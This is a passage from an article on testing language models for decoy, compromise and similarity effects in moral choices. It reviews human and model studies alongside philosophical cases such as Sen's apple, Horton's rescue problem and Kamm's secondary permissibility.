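In the study, three models played games in which earning more could conflict with a partner's earnings or with the environment. Each game had 500 scenarios, and the researchers repeated 100 of them ten times to see how much the choices varied. The full version of the formula for these games also allows for short-sighted planning and a habit of repeating the last move. Estimating preferences and errors together predicted choices in unseen scenarios better than estimating preferences and assuming almost perfect choice. Abels and colleagues warn that this doesn't establish a single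 correct way to divide choices into preference and error. For example, a small contribution to a shared fund could mean that the model gives little weight to the partner, or that it doesn't plan far enough ahead.

A tester can adapt this formula to compare formats by fitting one set of values to each dilemma but a separate precision and lapse rate to each menu size. If this predicts new answers as well as a version with different values for each menu, there is no need to assume a menu effect. The formula assumes that answers other than lapses follow Luce's rule. If the language model instead mixes several orderings, the version with separate values may predict better for that reason alone, so it is worth fitting a mixture too.

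### A sequence of checks

Most of these checks need only the answers that a careful comparison would collect anyway.

1. Use the same dilemmas, wording and reasoning settings for every menu, and shuffle the options. If a dilemma is unusable in one condition, leave it out of all of them. Run the first condition again at the end, in case the model has changed in the meantime.
2. Ask each question several times in each format, and check that the disagreement between formats exceeds the noise floor.
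3. Compare the direct shares for the two options that switched places. If those agree, the aggregation rule caused the reversal.
4. For first choices from a menu, check whether the share in pairs lies within the range that fixed orderings allow. If it does, averaging across dilemmas could be the whole explanation.
5. Look inside each dilemma. An action that wins more than half of the answers on the long menu must also win more than half against each rival alone, under any mixture of orderings. An action that leads with less than half can lose a pair without any menu effect.
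6. Test regularity on every menu and its shorter versions, allowing for the number of comparisons, since a few small rises will appear by chance. If the data include all the menus, test the Block-Marschak conditions as well.
7. Where regularity fails, estimate the lapse rate separately for each menu size, and see whether the extra lapses are enough to produce the rise.
8. If they aren't, keep the two original actions in the same positions and change only the third. Extra lapses should raise a weak action's share by about the same amount whichever action the tester adds, while a menu effect will usually depend on what the added action is.

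## Testing models with decoys and added options

Random answers raise the share of any weak option, whichever third option the tester adds. A sharper test of menu effects therefore adds an option that should help one particular original option and not the other. Research on human choice describes three effects that such a test can use. In the *attraction effect*, adding a decoy makes people more likely to choose the option that beats it. In the *similarity effect*, a new option draws choices mainly from the option it most resembles. In the *compromise effect*, adding an extreme option helps whichever option is now in the middle.

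Suppose a rescue service can carry out only one plan. Plan A has a 60% chance of saving ten people, and plan B has a 90% chance of saving six. The decoy is a plan with a 90% chance of saving five. It is worse than B, but it isn't worse than A in every respect, because it is more likely to work. The strictest definition of a decoy would exclude this plan because it ties with B on probability, but Hao and Lewis (2024), in *Ethical choice reversals*, allow a tie on one attribute if the decoy is worse on the other.

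Changing the numbers turns the same dilemma into a test of each effect.

| Added plan | How it compares | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of saving five | Worse than B, but not than A | Attraction: B gains |
| 50% chance of saving ten | Worse than A, but not than B | Attraction: A gains |
| 50% chance of saving five | Worse than both | Little change |
| 90% chance of saving six other people | As good as B | Similarity: B loses more than A |
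| Certain to save five | Puts B in the middle | Compromise: B gains |
| 30% chance of saving eighteen | Puts A in the middle | Compromise: A gains |

The similarity effect is the weakest evidence of a menu effect because a mixture of fixed orderings can also produce it. The attraction effect is much stronger evidence because adding an option raises the share of a plan already on the menu, which violates regularity. A compromise effect violates regularity only if the middle plan's own share rises, not just its share relative to the other original plan.

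One explanation of attraction is that choosers go by an option's rank on each attribute. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* shows how a decoy can reverse their choice by changing the ranks. In a simple version, a plan scores one point for each rival it beats on each attribute, and half a point for a tie. A and B start with one point each. When the decoy is added, A has two points, both for lives saved. B has two and a half, with one point for beating the decoy on lives, one for beating A on probability, and half a point for tying with the decoy on probability. Someone who gave lives slightly more weight than probability would choose A from the pair but B from the three.

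### Controls and what to report

The two plans need to be close enough for a decoy to affect the choice. Plan A saves six people on average and plan B saves 5.4, so a model that multiplies the numbers will choose A whatever other options it is given. Reducing the number of people A can save to nine makes the averages equal. The decoy for A then needs to save nine as well.

The tester should also ask the model to choose between each decoy and the plan that is supposed to beat it. If the model often picks the decoy, it doesn't see the option as inferior and the test will not work. For the main questions, the controls are:

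- a decoy for each side, so that a general drift towards the safer plan doesn't look like attraction;
- a filler option that is worse than both plans, to show what happens when the menu merely gets longer;
- all six orders of the three options, with the labels shuffled as well;
- a new conversation for every question, so that the model can't repeat an earlier answer.

Suppose a model chooses plan A in 60% of answers and plan B in 40% when it sees only those two. When the decoy for B is added, B's share is 52%. When the decoy for A is added instead, A's share is 67%. The most useful number to report is the total of these last two shares, here 119%. Under regularity, a decoy cannot raise either plan's share above its share in the pair. The shares in the pair add up to 100%, so a higher total means that at least one plan gained from its decoy.

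This total is also hard to inflate by accident. Mixtures of orderings can't push it above 100%, and neither can pooling dilemmas, as long as both menus use the same ones. Random answers pull it towards 67%, because each plan gets a third of them. The tester should still report the share in the pair and how often the model chose the decoy, since random answers could hide a real attraction effect by pulling the total slightly below 100%.

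### Decoys in human ethical choices

Hao and Lewis's experiments on people are a good template for testing models on moral questions. In the first, 51 students chose among rescue plans after a hurricane. One pair of plans offered a 40% chance of saving 25 people or a 30% chance of saving 33. Each student saw a pair twice, once with a decoy worse than the first plan, such as a 40% chance of saving 22, and once with a decoy worse than the second, such as a 25% chance of saving 33. Every menu had three plans, so a change in the number of options could not affect the result.

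Most students chose the same plan both times, so the informative cases are those who switched. These students either picked the plan that beat the decoy each time (a switch towards the decoys) or picked the other plan each time (a switch away from them). Careless answers should produce both kinds equally often, so Hao and Lewis report switches towards the decoys as a share of all switches, where 0.5 means no effect.

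The share was 0.84 for decoys that were worse on one attribute and 0.76 for decoys that were worse on both. It was 0.33 for control options that were worse than both plans, but with so few switches that figure is compatible with 0.5. When 150 other students chose among gambles with the same numbers but dollars in place of lives, the shares were lower, at 0.66 and 0.57.

Two larger experiments, with 475 and 456 people, used dilemmas that didn't reduce to arithmetic. In one dilemma, a sheriff has to release a prisoner from an overcrowded jail, and the prisoners differ in why they committed a robbery and how likely they are to do it again. In another, faster delivery of an emergency drug causes more pollution. The table covers decoys that were worse on one attribute and gives the share of switches towards them.

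| Dilemma | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Rescue: lives and probability | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Car accident: type of injury and probability | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Drug delivery: speed and pollution | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| Prisoner: motive and risk of reoffending | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Prisoner: motive and victim's age | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Laptop: price and treatment of workers | 0.43 | 0.93 |
| Boots: price and treatment of workers | 0.24 | 0.82 |

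The results from the laptop and boots dilemmas depended heavily on the materials. In the second experiment, the prices may have been too close to matter, so people looked mainly at how the company treated its workers. Hao and Lewis widened the price gaps for the third experiment, and the effect became very strong. They also made other changes, including moving from separate days to a single session, so the prices may not fully explain the difference.

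People also disagree about how to rank the levels of a moral attribute. Before the second experiment, 57 students compared the levels of each attribute two at a time, and Hao and Lewis kept the attributes whose levels more than half of the students ranked the same way. A large minority may still disagree with that ranking. Someone who finds it more forgivable to rob for a sick parent than for a sick child will see the intended decoy as the better option. In a dilemma about which disaster survivor to rescue, people chose the "decoy" more than 40% of the time, and Hao and Lewis left that dilemma out of the main analysis. Simulated choosers given the students' rankings reproduced part of the variation between dilemmas.

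In the third experiment, some people first read an explanation of what it means for one option to dominate another. The explanation made no detectable difference to how often they switched.

### From shopping to hiring

The early tests of language models used consumer goods. In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) asked models to choose among frying pans, phones, cars and houses described by price and quality. They compared choices between two products with choices made after adding a decoy, and presented the options in every order. They measured the change in how often models chose the product that beats the decoy, separately for decoys that favour the more expensive product and those that favour the cheaper one.

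The two scores add up to the amount by which the total described above exceeds 100%, as long as both use the same two-product answers as their baseline.

| Model | Decoy favours expensive product | Decoy favours cheaper product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 DaVinci | −0.15 | −0.17 | −0.32 |
| DaVinci-002 (instruction-tuned) | −0.13 | −0.08 | −0.21 |
| DaVinci-003 (instruction-tuned, with human feedback) | −0.02 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
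| T5 | 0.02 | −0.15 | −0.13 |
| Flan-T5 (instruction-tuned) | −0.18 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.03 | −0.05 | −0.02 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.24 | −0.03 | 0.21 |

DaVinci's sum of −0.32 is almost exactly what random answers would give. Flan-T5's 0.20 is weak evidence of a decoy effect because the score beside it is −0.18. If the model rarely chose the decoy, the cheaper product gained about the same amount whichever product the decoy was meant to help. Only Mistral 7B Instruct shows a large effect. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, introduces or strengthens such biases. The sums rise with tuning in all three families, but part of that rise could come from tuned models answering less randomly.

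Hiring tests give clearer results. Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now old, act as recruiters for six jobs. For a nursing job, one candidate had three years' experience in clinical decisions and six in patient care, and the other had the reverse. The decoy had two and five years, worse than the first candidate on both skills but better than the second on patient care. The researchers told the models that the two skills were equally important. They presented the candidates in every order, read GPT-3.5's probabilities directly, and took 600 answers from GPT-4 for each choice.

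The decoy raised its target's share for all six jobs with GPT-3.5 and for five with GPT-4. The exception was the mechanical engineer job, but the effect appeared there too when the decoy had the same degree as the target. Valkanova and Yordanov then tried decoys with every combination of qualifications. Decoys worse than only the competitor helped the competitor, while decoys worse than both candidates had little influence. This pattern is hard to attribute to random answers or a general preference for one skill. The effect persisted when the instructions warned about decoys.

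GPT-4 also showed strong signs of a compromise effect. It chose the target more often when an added candidate, with one year of one skill and eight of the other, made the target the most balanced of the three. It chose the target less often when the added candidate was the most balanced. With GPT-3.5, the attraction effect was stronger when the decoy had the same gender as the target, although gender had nothing to do with the qualifications.

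Hiring has moral stakes, but these candidates differed only in experience and education. The study shows that a decoy can change a model's decision about people, but not that it can change how a model ranks values such as honesty and loyalty.

Results from models that imitate particular people should be interpreted separately, because they show what the model predicts someone else will choose. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave GPT-4.1 a person's answers to more than 500 questions and had it answer new questions as that person. One of their nineteen studies looked at context effects in consumer choice. The people showed an attraction effect, but neither they nor their simulated versions showed a compromise effect. Across all nineteen studies, the model's predictions had an average correlation of only 0.20 with the people's real answers.

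### A test that found similarity instead

*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (October 2026) tested the text-sorting model Jev with nearly 300,000 calls, using hypotheses and an analysis fixed in advance. For each text, the researchers added a third category to the correct one and the strongest wrong one. The attraction effect would predict that adding a category similar to the wrong one makes the model more likely to choose the wrong one.

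Adding a category similar to the wrong answer instead multiplied the odds in favour of the right one by about 1.1 (95% confidence interval 1.08 to 1.13). The new category took probability from the answer it resembled, as in the similarity effect. Adding a category similar to the right answer had no detectable effect on the odds. A true decoy is worse than an existing option on some attributes and equal on others, but these categories were only similar to an existing one, so the study provides little evidence about what a true decoy would do.

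The results are more useful as a warning about procedure. All of these figures come from questions that listed the added category last. When it was listed first, the similar wrong category had about twice the effect, and the category similar to the right answer now helped the right answer. A tester who always listed the decoy first could easily mistake this for attraction. Longer lists also caused larger shifts. The odds typically changed by a factor of 1.3 with four categories and about 2.8 with 255, mostly from unrelated subjects.

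Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each category almost eliminated the dependence on the list but lowered accuracy by 8.7 percentage points. Qwen3.5-4B, a small general language model, was much less stable than Jev when its prompt listed all the categories. Adding one category typically changed Qwen's odds by a factor of two to three.

### When the added options are good ones

Choi and colleagues ran the largest comparison of moral choices from short and long lists of options, and they added options that a sensible person might well prefer. Their MoralAltDataset contains 307 dilemmas, each with two original options. About half involve people in situations adapted from film plots, and the rest involve AI systems. Each dilemma also has an added compromise that keeps an important aim from each side, and an added option that reframes the conflict, for instance by bringing in a new principle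 or someone the original options left out.

In the software dilemma from earlier sections, a new option might be a compromise between secrecy and a public report, such as telling the users now and publishing the details once a fix is ready. Adding this compromise differs from the compromise effect, in which adding an extreme option makes an existing middle option more likely to be chosen.

People wrote the extra options for 164 dilemmas. GPT-5 wrote them for the other 143, and the researchers filtered its output. Fifteen models judged the dilemmas in two versions, one with the two original options and one with all four. The researchers asked each model in five wordings, with the options shuffled, and took the majority answer. Thirty-one people also took part, with five judging each dilemma and different people doing each version. The table shows how often either added option was chosen.

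| Chooser | Options written by people | Options written by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Human participants | 60.4% | 62.2% |
| GPT-5 | 45.1% | 90.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 47.6% | 87.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.4% | 66.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.6% | 88.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30.5% | 69.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 23.2% | 74.8% |
| Average of 15 models | 41.0% | 82.0% |

The models chose an added option twice as often when GPT-5 had written it as when a person had, while people chose the two kinds about equally often. Every model showed this gap, so it isn't just GPT-5 favouring its own writing. The two sources covered different dilemmas, which may explain some of the gap. GPT-5's options may also have been better, since 61 other people who compared extra options for the same dilemmas generally preferred GPT-5's to those written by people. It is odd, then, that the human participants didn't choose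 GPT-5's options more often.

The instructions also made models more likely to choose the added options. They were to pick the choice that was ethical, feasible and likely to help resolve the conflict, which favors compromises. With neutral instructions, all twelve models tested chose the added options less often. Claude Opus 4.5's share fell from 66% to 53% and GPT-5's from 66% to 62%. The added options were still popular, with shares between 39% and 64%.

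None of this by itself violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. A model that prefers the compromise to both original options should choose it when it is available, which lowers the original options' shares. Suppose a model chooses the first original option in 60% of dilemmas and the second in 40%. If those shares fall to 24% and 16% when options are added, the added options account for the other 60% of choices, and the ratio between the original two is still 3 to 2.

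The test would check whether adding options changed the model's preference between the original two. When a model picks an original option from the four, the tester can check whether it also picks that option from the two, as with care and fairness. This check covers about 40% of the dilemmas on average, or roughly 120 per model. Choi and colleagues collected both sets of answers but don't report this comparison. In the remaining dilemmas, the model chose an added option, so the tester would need a full ranking to see how the original two compare.

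The study also measured which values the chosen options expressed. In the dilemmas based on films, wisdom's share of the values in GPT-5's choices rose by 8.4 percentage points on the longer menu, and freedom's fell by 7.1. Among people, wisdom rose by 5.8 points and freedom fell by only 0.8. GPT-5 may only have chosen new options that another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, labelled as wise, so a researcher who ranked values by how often they appear in a model's choices could wrongly conclude that GPT-5 had come to care less about freedom.

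Choi and colleagues also report that models agreed with people more when people chose an added option than when they chose an original one. Some of this is expected, because the models chose added options about 60% of the time overall. They chose them in 65% to 69% of the dilemmas where most people did, and in about half of the dilemmas where most people didn't. The models followed the same considerations as people to some extent, but not closely.

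An option to leave the decision to chance raises the same problem. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), models allocating healthcare chose "decide randomly" in 79% of trials, but "decline to choose" in only 59%. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), models hardly ever chose to flip a coin between two patients, and did so less often than people. How often models choose such an option clearly varies with the wording and the case, but this doesn't show whether adding the option reversed the order of the other two. Similarly, a ranking that leaves out the "equal" and "depends" answers that Mahajan and colleagues allowed may differ from a forced-choice ranking even if the model's view of the two actions never changed.

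### Consistency across 161 menus

*The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2025) provides evidence on the other side. The study tested whether a stable set of preferences could explain a model's choices from many different menus. It asked 39 models five moral questions, such as whether it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings, or to use personal data without consent for a large public benefit. Each option on a menu was a set of five answers, one to each question, on a scale from 0 to 5.

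Every model was given 161 menus of 100 options each. Each menu had a different constraint, so agreeing more with one statement might require agreeing less with another on one menu and more with it on the next. If a model chose one set of answers when a second was available, its choices elsewhere shouldn't show that it preferred the second to the first, directly or through a chain of other choices. Economists call the exact form of this requirement the *generalized axiom of revealed preference*, and someone who always maximises a fixed utility satisfies it.

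Perfect consistency was too strict a standard, partly because each menu contained only a random sample of the possible answers. Seror therefore compared each model with simulated choosers that picked at random from the same menus. Seven models were more consistent than 95% of the random choosers, and two of those were more consistent than 99%. The seven included GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, which are all old models now.

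If all 39 models had been choosing at random, about two would have passed at the 95% level. Seven passed, well above that number, so at least some of the models had real structure in their choices. But the other 32 failed a test that only required them to be clearly better than random, so the results are not strong evidence that models in general have stable moral preferences. The models that passed had estimated ideal answers close to the middle of the scale, between 2.2 and 3.06. A model that chose whatever was nearest the middle would look very consistent without weighing honesty against kindness.

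The study doesn't rule out decoy effects either. It varied the menus by shifting the constraint and drawing 100 new options, but never compared the same two options with and without a deliberately chosen third. A model could pass the test and still favour whichever option beats a decoy, if the effect was small or such decoys were rare.

No published study seems to have used decoys to test the moral choices of current models. *Think Before You Lie* (2026), which studies when models recommend honesty over deception, notes that a third alternative can fundamentally change preferences but treats this as outside its scope. Rescue plans with explicit probabilities would probably make a poor test, since a current model can calculate the expected number of lives saved and consistently choose by it. Hao and Lewis's dilemmas about prisoners and drug deliveries are more promising, but the tester would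 first have to check how the model itself ranks the motives or levels of pollution. Testing a hundred such dilemmas with a decoy for each side, and with the three options in all six orders, would take 1,200 questions before any repeats.

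## When an added option is a good reason to change the ranking

Some added options, unlike a decoy, give a chooser a reason to rethink the other options, and a model that responds to them may be judging well. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued that choices alone can't show whether the chooser had such a reason. To decide whether a set of choices is consistent, an observer has to refer to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms.

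In Sen's best-known example, a dinner guest takes nothing when one apple is left in the bowl, but takes that same apple when there is another beside it. This breaks contraction consistency, because the guest accepts the apple from the longer menu and refuses it from the shorter one. The guest can reasonably want an apple and also not want to take the last one. The choices look confused only if the observer assumes that the guest cares about nothing except eating.

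In another of Sen's examples, someone would rather have tea with a distant acquaintance than go home, but goes home if the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. The tea is the same, but the guest has learned something about the host from the offer of cocaine, just as the restaurant customer learned something about the cook from the frog's legs.

Consistency doesn't show good judgement either, since someone who always picked the worst option by their own standards would satisfy contraction consistency. In *Is the idea of purely internal consistency of choice bizarre?* (2012), Sen argues that the idea is bizarre.

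A tester can supply the missing aim for a language model through the wording of the question. If the tester asks which action is most ethical, we can reasonably ask whether the added option bears on that. A change of answer is much harder to call a mistake if the tester only says "choose one".

### Describing the options more finely

A defender of IIA can reply that taking the last apple and taking an apple while leaving another are different options. The guest then follows a single ordering on both menus, with "take an apple and leave one" first, "take nothing" second and "take the last apple" third.

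But this reply can be used to defend any pattern of choices. If an option's description may include every fact about the menu, then "warn the users now" and "warn the users now, when a late warning is also available" are different options. No option would then appear on two menus, so no pattern of choices could violate IIA, and even a plain decoy effect would count as consistent.

Some philosophers therefore allow a finer description only if the difference could justify preferring one option to the other. Leaving an apple for someone else is such a difference, but the mere presence of a late warning is not. This makes IIA testable again, but the tester must judge which differences matter morally, which is the kind of outside standard Sen said was necessary. It is best to make this judgment before seeing the model's answers, since a tester can usually think of some relevant difference afterwards.

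### When a better rescue makes a lesser one wrong

Joe Horton's "The All or Nothing Problem" (2017) describes a case in which an added option seems to change what a person may do. A building is about to collapse on two children. A bystander can do nothing, save one child at the cost of both arms, or save both children at the same cost. The problem develops in four steps:

1. If the only options are to do nothing or to save one child, the bystander may do either, because losing both arms is too much for morality to demand.
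2. When saving both becomes possible, saving only one seems wrong. Leaving the second child to die spares the bystander nothing.
3. Doing nothing still seems permissible, because a rescue costs as much as before.
4. If doing nothing is permissible and saving one is wrong, it seems to follow that the bystander ought to save neither child rather than save one. That is hard to accept, since it discourages someone from saving a child.

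This pattern passes contraction consistency, because any option on both menus that is acceptable on the long one is also acceptable on the short one. It fails property beta, because doing nothing and saving one are both acceptable on the short menu, but only doing nothing stays acceptable on the long one. A tester who checks only contraction consistency would miss this failure.

Horton's solution is that a bystander who is willing to lose both arms to save one child can't use that sacrifice as an excuse for not saving two. The bystander therefore ought to save both children or, failing that, do the next best thing and save one. Pummer (2019), in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*, raises two difficulties. On this view, people who make sacrifices for others never go beyond the call of duty, because their willingness to make the sacrifice turns it into a duty. Selfish people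 also seem to have fewer duties, since if two bystanders walk away, only the one who was willing to help has done wrong.

Pummer instead rejects the fourth step, using a case with higher stakes. Pressing one button saves a hundred children. Pressing another saves the same hundred and also prevents a separate child from losing a foot. Either button drops the person who presses it into a pit of red-hot coals. Doing nothing seems permissible, and pressing the first button seems wrong because pressing the second is no worse for the person who presses it. The fourth step would then imply that anyone who isn't going to press the second button ought to let all hundred children die, which is absurd. Pummer concludes that saving only one child in Horton's case is wrong but *conditionally permissible*, meaning that a bystander who isn't going to save both may still save one.

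Muñoz, in *Three Paradoxes of Supererogation*, explains the pattern by distinguishing reasons from prerogatives. Reasons count in favour of an act. Prerogatives, such as the right not to sacrifice one's own body, make an act permissible without counting in its favour.

| | Do nothing | Save one | Save both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Prerogatives | 10 | 0 | 0 |

One option rules out another if the reasons for it exceed the other's reasons and prerogatives combined. The reasons for saving both come to 10, which exceeds the total of 5 for saving one but not the total of 11 for doing nothing. Saving one doesn't rule out doing nothing either. So when all three options are available, saving one is wrong and doing nothing is permissible, even though there is more reason to save one than to do nothing. Muñoz accepts this result and gives up the common assumption that a wrong act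 is always worse than a permissible one. Others keep the assumption but reject another premise. Douglas Portmore, for example, denies that there is more moral reason to save one child than none.

In Muñoz's account, how two options compare doesn't depend on what other options are available. Saving one is wrong when saving both is also possible, because saving both rules it out. A tester could therefore predict the three-option verdict from pairwise questions, as long as the model can answer that both options are permissible. Under Copeland's rule, with half a point for each tie, saving both scores 1.5, doing nothing scores 1 and saving one scores 0.5. This ranks doing nothing above saving one, although the two tie when compared directly.

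The wording of a ranking question also matters. Ranking the options by the strength of the reasons for them always puts saving both first, saving one second and doing nothing last, whereas ranking them by permissibility puts saving one last. If a model interprets "rank from best to worst" by the first standard for one set of options and by the second for another, its ranking can reverse even if it isn't confused about the case.

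### When a worse harm makes a lesser one permissible

In Horton's case, adding an option makes another option wrong. Under Frances Kamm's *principle of secondary permissibility*, adding an option can instead make another one permissible. *Contrastive consent and secondary permissibility* (Pummer, 2022) explains the principle with three cases, each of which begins with a trolley that is about to kill five people. One way to save them is to turn the trolley onto a sixth person, who dies. Another is to hurl that person at the trolley, which leaves them paralysed from the waist down. The table gives the verdicts that Pummer says most people find plausible.

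| Ways to save the five | Turning the trolley | Hurling the person |
|---|---|---|
| Turning only | Permissible | – |
| Hurling only | – | Wrong |
| Both | Wrong | Permissible |

The first two verdicts differ because turning the trolley harms the sixth person as a side effect, while hurling uses them as a means of stopping it. But when both are possible, hurling saves the same five people and does less harm to the same victim. It therefore becomes permissible as a substitute for turning, and turning becomes wrong because it does more harm than necessary.

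These verdicts violate contraction consistency, because hurling is acceptable on the long menu but not when turning is removed. A model that followed them would also violate regularity, because it would never hurl the person when the only alternative was to do nothing, but would often do so once turning was added. This would be strong evidence of a menu effect, but it would not be evidence that the model had made a mistake.

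Philosophers disagree about why the verdicts hold. The simplest explanation is that hurling is permissible because it does less harm than turning, which would have been permissible if hurling weren't an option. Pummer credits Peter Graham with a counterexample in which both ways of saving the five use the victim as a means, one by killing and the other by paralysing. The victim would agree to be killed only if there were no other way to save the five. Killing would therefore be permissible if it were the only option, but that doesn't make it permissible to paralyse the victim without their agreement.

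A better version of the principle has two conditions. A harm must not be too large for the good it does, given how it brings that good about, and there must be no acceptable way to achieve the same good with less harm. On its own, hurling fails the first condition, but it is exempt if turning meets that condition, achieves the same good and is worse for the victim. Turning then fails the second condition, because hurling has become an acceptable way to achieve the same good with less harm.

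Pummer objects that this ignores what the victim wants, and holds that hurling becomes permissible when the victim gives *contrastive consent*, for example by saying "don't harm me, but if you're going to, hurl me". Graham (2023), in *Is Contrastive Consent Necessary for Secondary Permissibility?*, replies that hurling would be permissible even if the victim said no such thing or was indifferent between the two harms. For Graham, the most that could be required is that the victim does not prefer having the trolley turned onto them.

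Other critics reject the principle itself. Daniel Schwartz (2016), in *Against substitutive harm*, denies that the victims end up no worse off than they would permissibly have been, and sees no moral difference between these cases and ordinary harming as a means. *Why Kamm's Principle of Secondary Permissibility Cannot Save the Doctrine* (2015) objects that the principle permits killings against the spirit of the doctrine of double effect, the traditional rule against using people as means. Because the principle is disputed, a tester shouldn't mark a model down just for following or rejecting it.

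### Adding options to the footbridge case

Peter Unger made a bolder claim about added options in *Living High and Letting Die* (1996). Most people think it is wrong to push a heavy man off a footbridge to stop a trolley that will kill several others. Unger argued that this judgement is misguided, and that people would abandon it if they saw several other ways to intervene, each of which would kill more people than pushing the man.

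*When killing the heavy man seems right* (Wiegmann and Meyer, 2015) tested this in three online experiments, with 300, 300 and 200 participants before exclusions. The first used Unger's own scenario, in which a remote control sends a heavy man on roller skates into the trolley's path. The others used a runaway train, nine railway workers and a man on a bridge. The longer menus added two options in the first experiment and four in the others. In the third experiment, everyone saw both menus, and the table gives their answers to the one they saw first.

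| Experiment | Sacrifice the man: two options | Sacrifice the man: longer menu | Do nothing: two options | Do nothing: longer menu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 83% | 75% | 17% | 7.5% |
| Second | 56% | 52% | 44% | 17% |
| Third | 29% | 71% | 71% | 14% |

Wiegmann and Meyer compared only the people who chose one of the two original options. In the second experiment, 75% of these people sacrificed the man when given the longer list of options, compared with 56% when given only two, a statistically significant rise. In the first experiment, the rise from 83% to 91% was not statistically significant.

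However, the share of all participants who sacrificed the man fell slightly in both experiments. The added options mainly reduced the share who did nothing. Someone who refuses to push but is willing to redirect a train would switch from doing nothing to redirecting when that option is added, without changing their mind about pushing. A mix of people with different fixed rankings can therefore explain the result.

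In the third experiment, the share of people favoring pushing rose from 29% with two options to 71% with six, which violates regularity, but the question also changed. People given two options answered yes or no to whether Carl, a railway employee, should do the proposed action, while people given six picked the option he should choose. The new wording may explain much of the rise, since 56% favored pushing when they picked from a list of two. The six-option figure also rose between the experiments, from 52% to 71%, which is more than sampling error easily explains.

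People who had already judged the six-option version were much more likely to endorse pushing in the two-option version (74%) than people who saw the two-option version first (29%). Showing a model both versions in one conversation could produce the same carry-over.

Asking whether pushing is permissible avoids the problem of new options drawing away choices. In *To Push or Not to Push*, Weijers (2015) asked this of 468 undergraduates, who read that a pedestrian had pushed the man and saw two, three or five options. With two options, 41.8% called the push permissible, compared with a clear majority with five. The three-option and five-option results both differed significantly from the two-option result. This is better evidence that added options change the moral judgement itself. But one of the five options was to push a man who was holding another man, killing both. A commenter pointed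 out that this is a decoy for the ordinary push, and Weijers agreed that it might explain the difference between the three-option and five-option versions.

Training in ethics doesn't seem to prevent the effect. In *Intuitive Expertise and Irrelevant Options*, Wiegmann, Horvath and Meyer (2020) found that added options raised ratings of pushing, and that moral philosophers were no less susceptible than other people. Horvath and Wiegmann later included a moral decoy among the five framing effects they tested on both groups in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*. The decoy effect reached significance only by a weaker, one-sided test. If experts respond to added options too, carelessness is a less likely explanation, but the experts could still be wrong.

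Adding an option doesn't always make people judge pushing more favourably. In *Trolley problems in context*, Shallow, Iliev and Medin (2011) had 168 students rate each action from −3 (disapprove) to +3 (approve). Pushing killed one person and doing nothing killed five. In some versions, students could also flip a switch that killed either two people or four.

| Options shown | Pushing | Switch | Doing nothing |
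|---|---|---|---|
| Push, do nothing | −0.70 | – | 0.19 |
| Switch killing two, do nothing | – | 1.07 | −0.40 |
| Switch killing four, do nothing | – | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Push, switch killing two, do nothing | −1.33 | −0.95 | 0.23 |
| Push, switch killing four, do nothing | −0.24 | −0.57 | −0.86 |

Approval of pushing fell when an added switch option killed two people and rose when it killed four. Shallow and colleagues interpret this as a similarity effect, since killing two is closer to pushing and killing four is closer to doing nothing. The difference between the two three-option versions is statistically reliable, though one of them had only 21 students. The evidence for a change from the two-option version is weaker, because neither shift exceeds about 1.5 standard errors.

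The largest change was in ratings of the switch that killed two people. Of the students who could only flip it or do nothing, 79% approved of flipping it, compared with 23% of those who could also push the man. Pushing him would kill fewer people, but Horton's reasoning doesn't seem to justify the drop. In Horton's case the better rescue is permissible, whereas only 12% of the students who saw all three options approved of pushing, and it is hard to see how an option that people reject can make another one wrong.

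In *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right* (2017), Barak-Corren, Bazerman and colleagues divided 300 people into three groups. In the first group, 75.5% would divert a runaway boxcar from three workers onto one. In the second, 41% would drop a man through a trapdoor to save five people. The third group faced both emergencies but had time to act in only one. In that group, 45% would drop the man, 18.1% would divert the boxcar and 37.2% would do nothing.

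People reverse their ranking of diverting and dropping in the combined version, but diverting the boxcar now also means leaving five people to die in the other emergency. Switching from diverting to dropping could therefore be a sensible response to a different choice. When follow-up experiments required people to pick one of the two harmful actions, they preferred the one that saved more lives.

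### Sorting a model's menu effects

Once a tester has ruled out noise and averaging, three questions help to decide whether a menu effect is justified:

- *Duties.* Does the added option change what anyone owes to anyone else, for example by making an original option needlessly harmful?
- *Information.* Does it reveal something about the situation that the shorter menu left out?
- *Meaning.* Does it change what choosing an original option amounts to, as a second apple does?

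If the answer to all three is no, the effect is probably an error. If any answer is yes, the tester can check whether the model's explanation mentions the relevant change. If it does, that is some evidence in the model's favour, but models can write plausible reasons that had nothing to do with their choice.

A stronger check is to vary the reason and the menu separately. To test for information, the tester can state the new fact in the two-option question and see whether the answer changes in the same way. The tester can check for a change in meaning similarly, by spelling out in the two-option question what each option now involves. To test for a change in duties, the tester can keep the added option but alter the feature that creates the duty. In Kamm's case, the person who would be hurled could be someone the trolley would never have hit. Hurling would then no longer be a lesser harm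 to the same victim, so Kamm's principle would no longer support it.

The late warning in the software dilemma is a simple decoy. It creates no duty, reveals nothing about the flaw and doesn't change either original action. If the model switches from the report to the immediate warning and explains that the warning is "prompt and supportive", it has explained why the immediate warning is better than the late one. It has given no new reason to prefer the immediate warning to the report, so the tester should count the switch as an error.

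For Horton's case, the tester can ask which actions are permissible under four conditions:

1. The bystander can do nothing or save one child. Both should be permissible.
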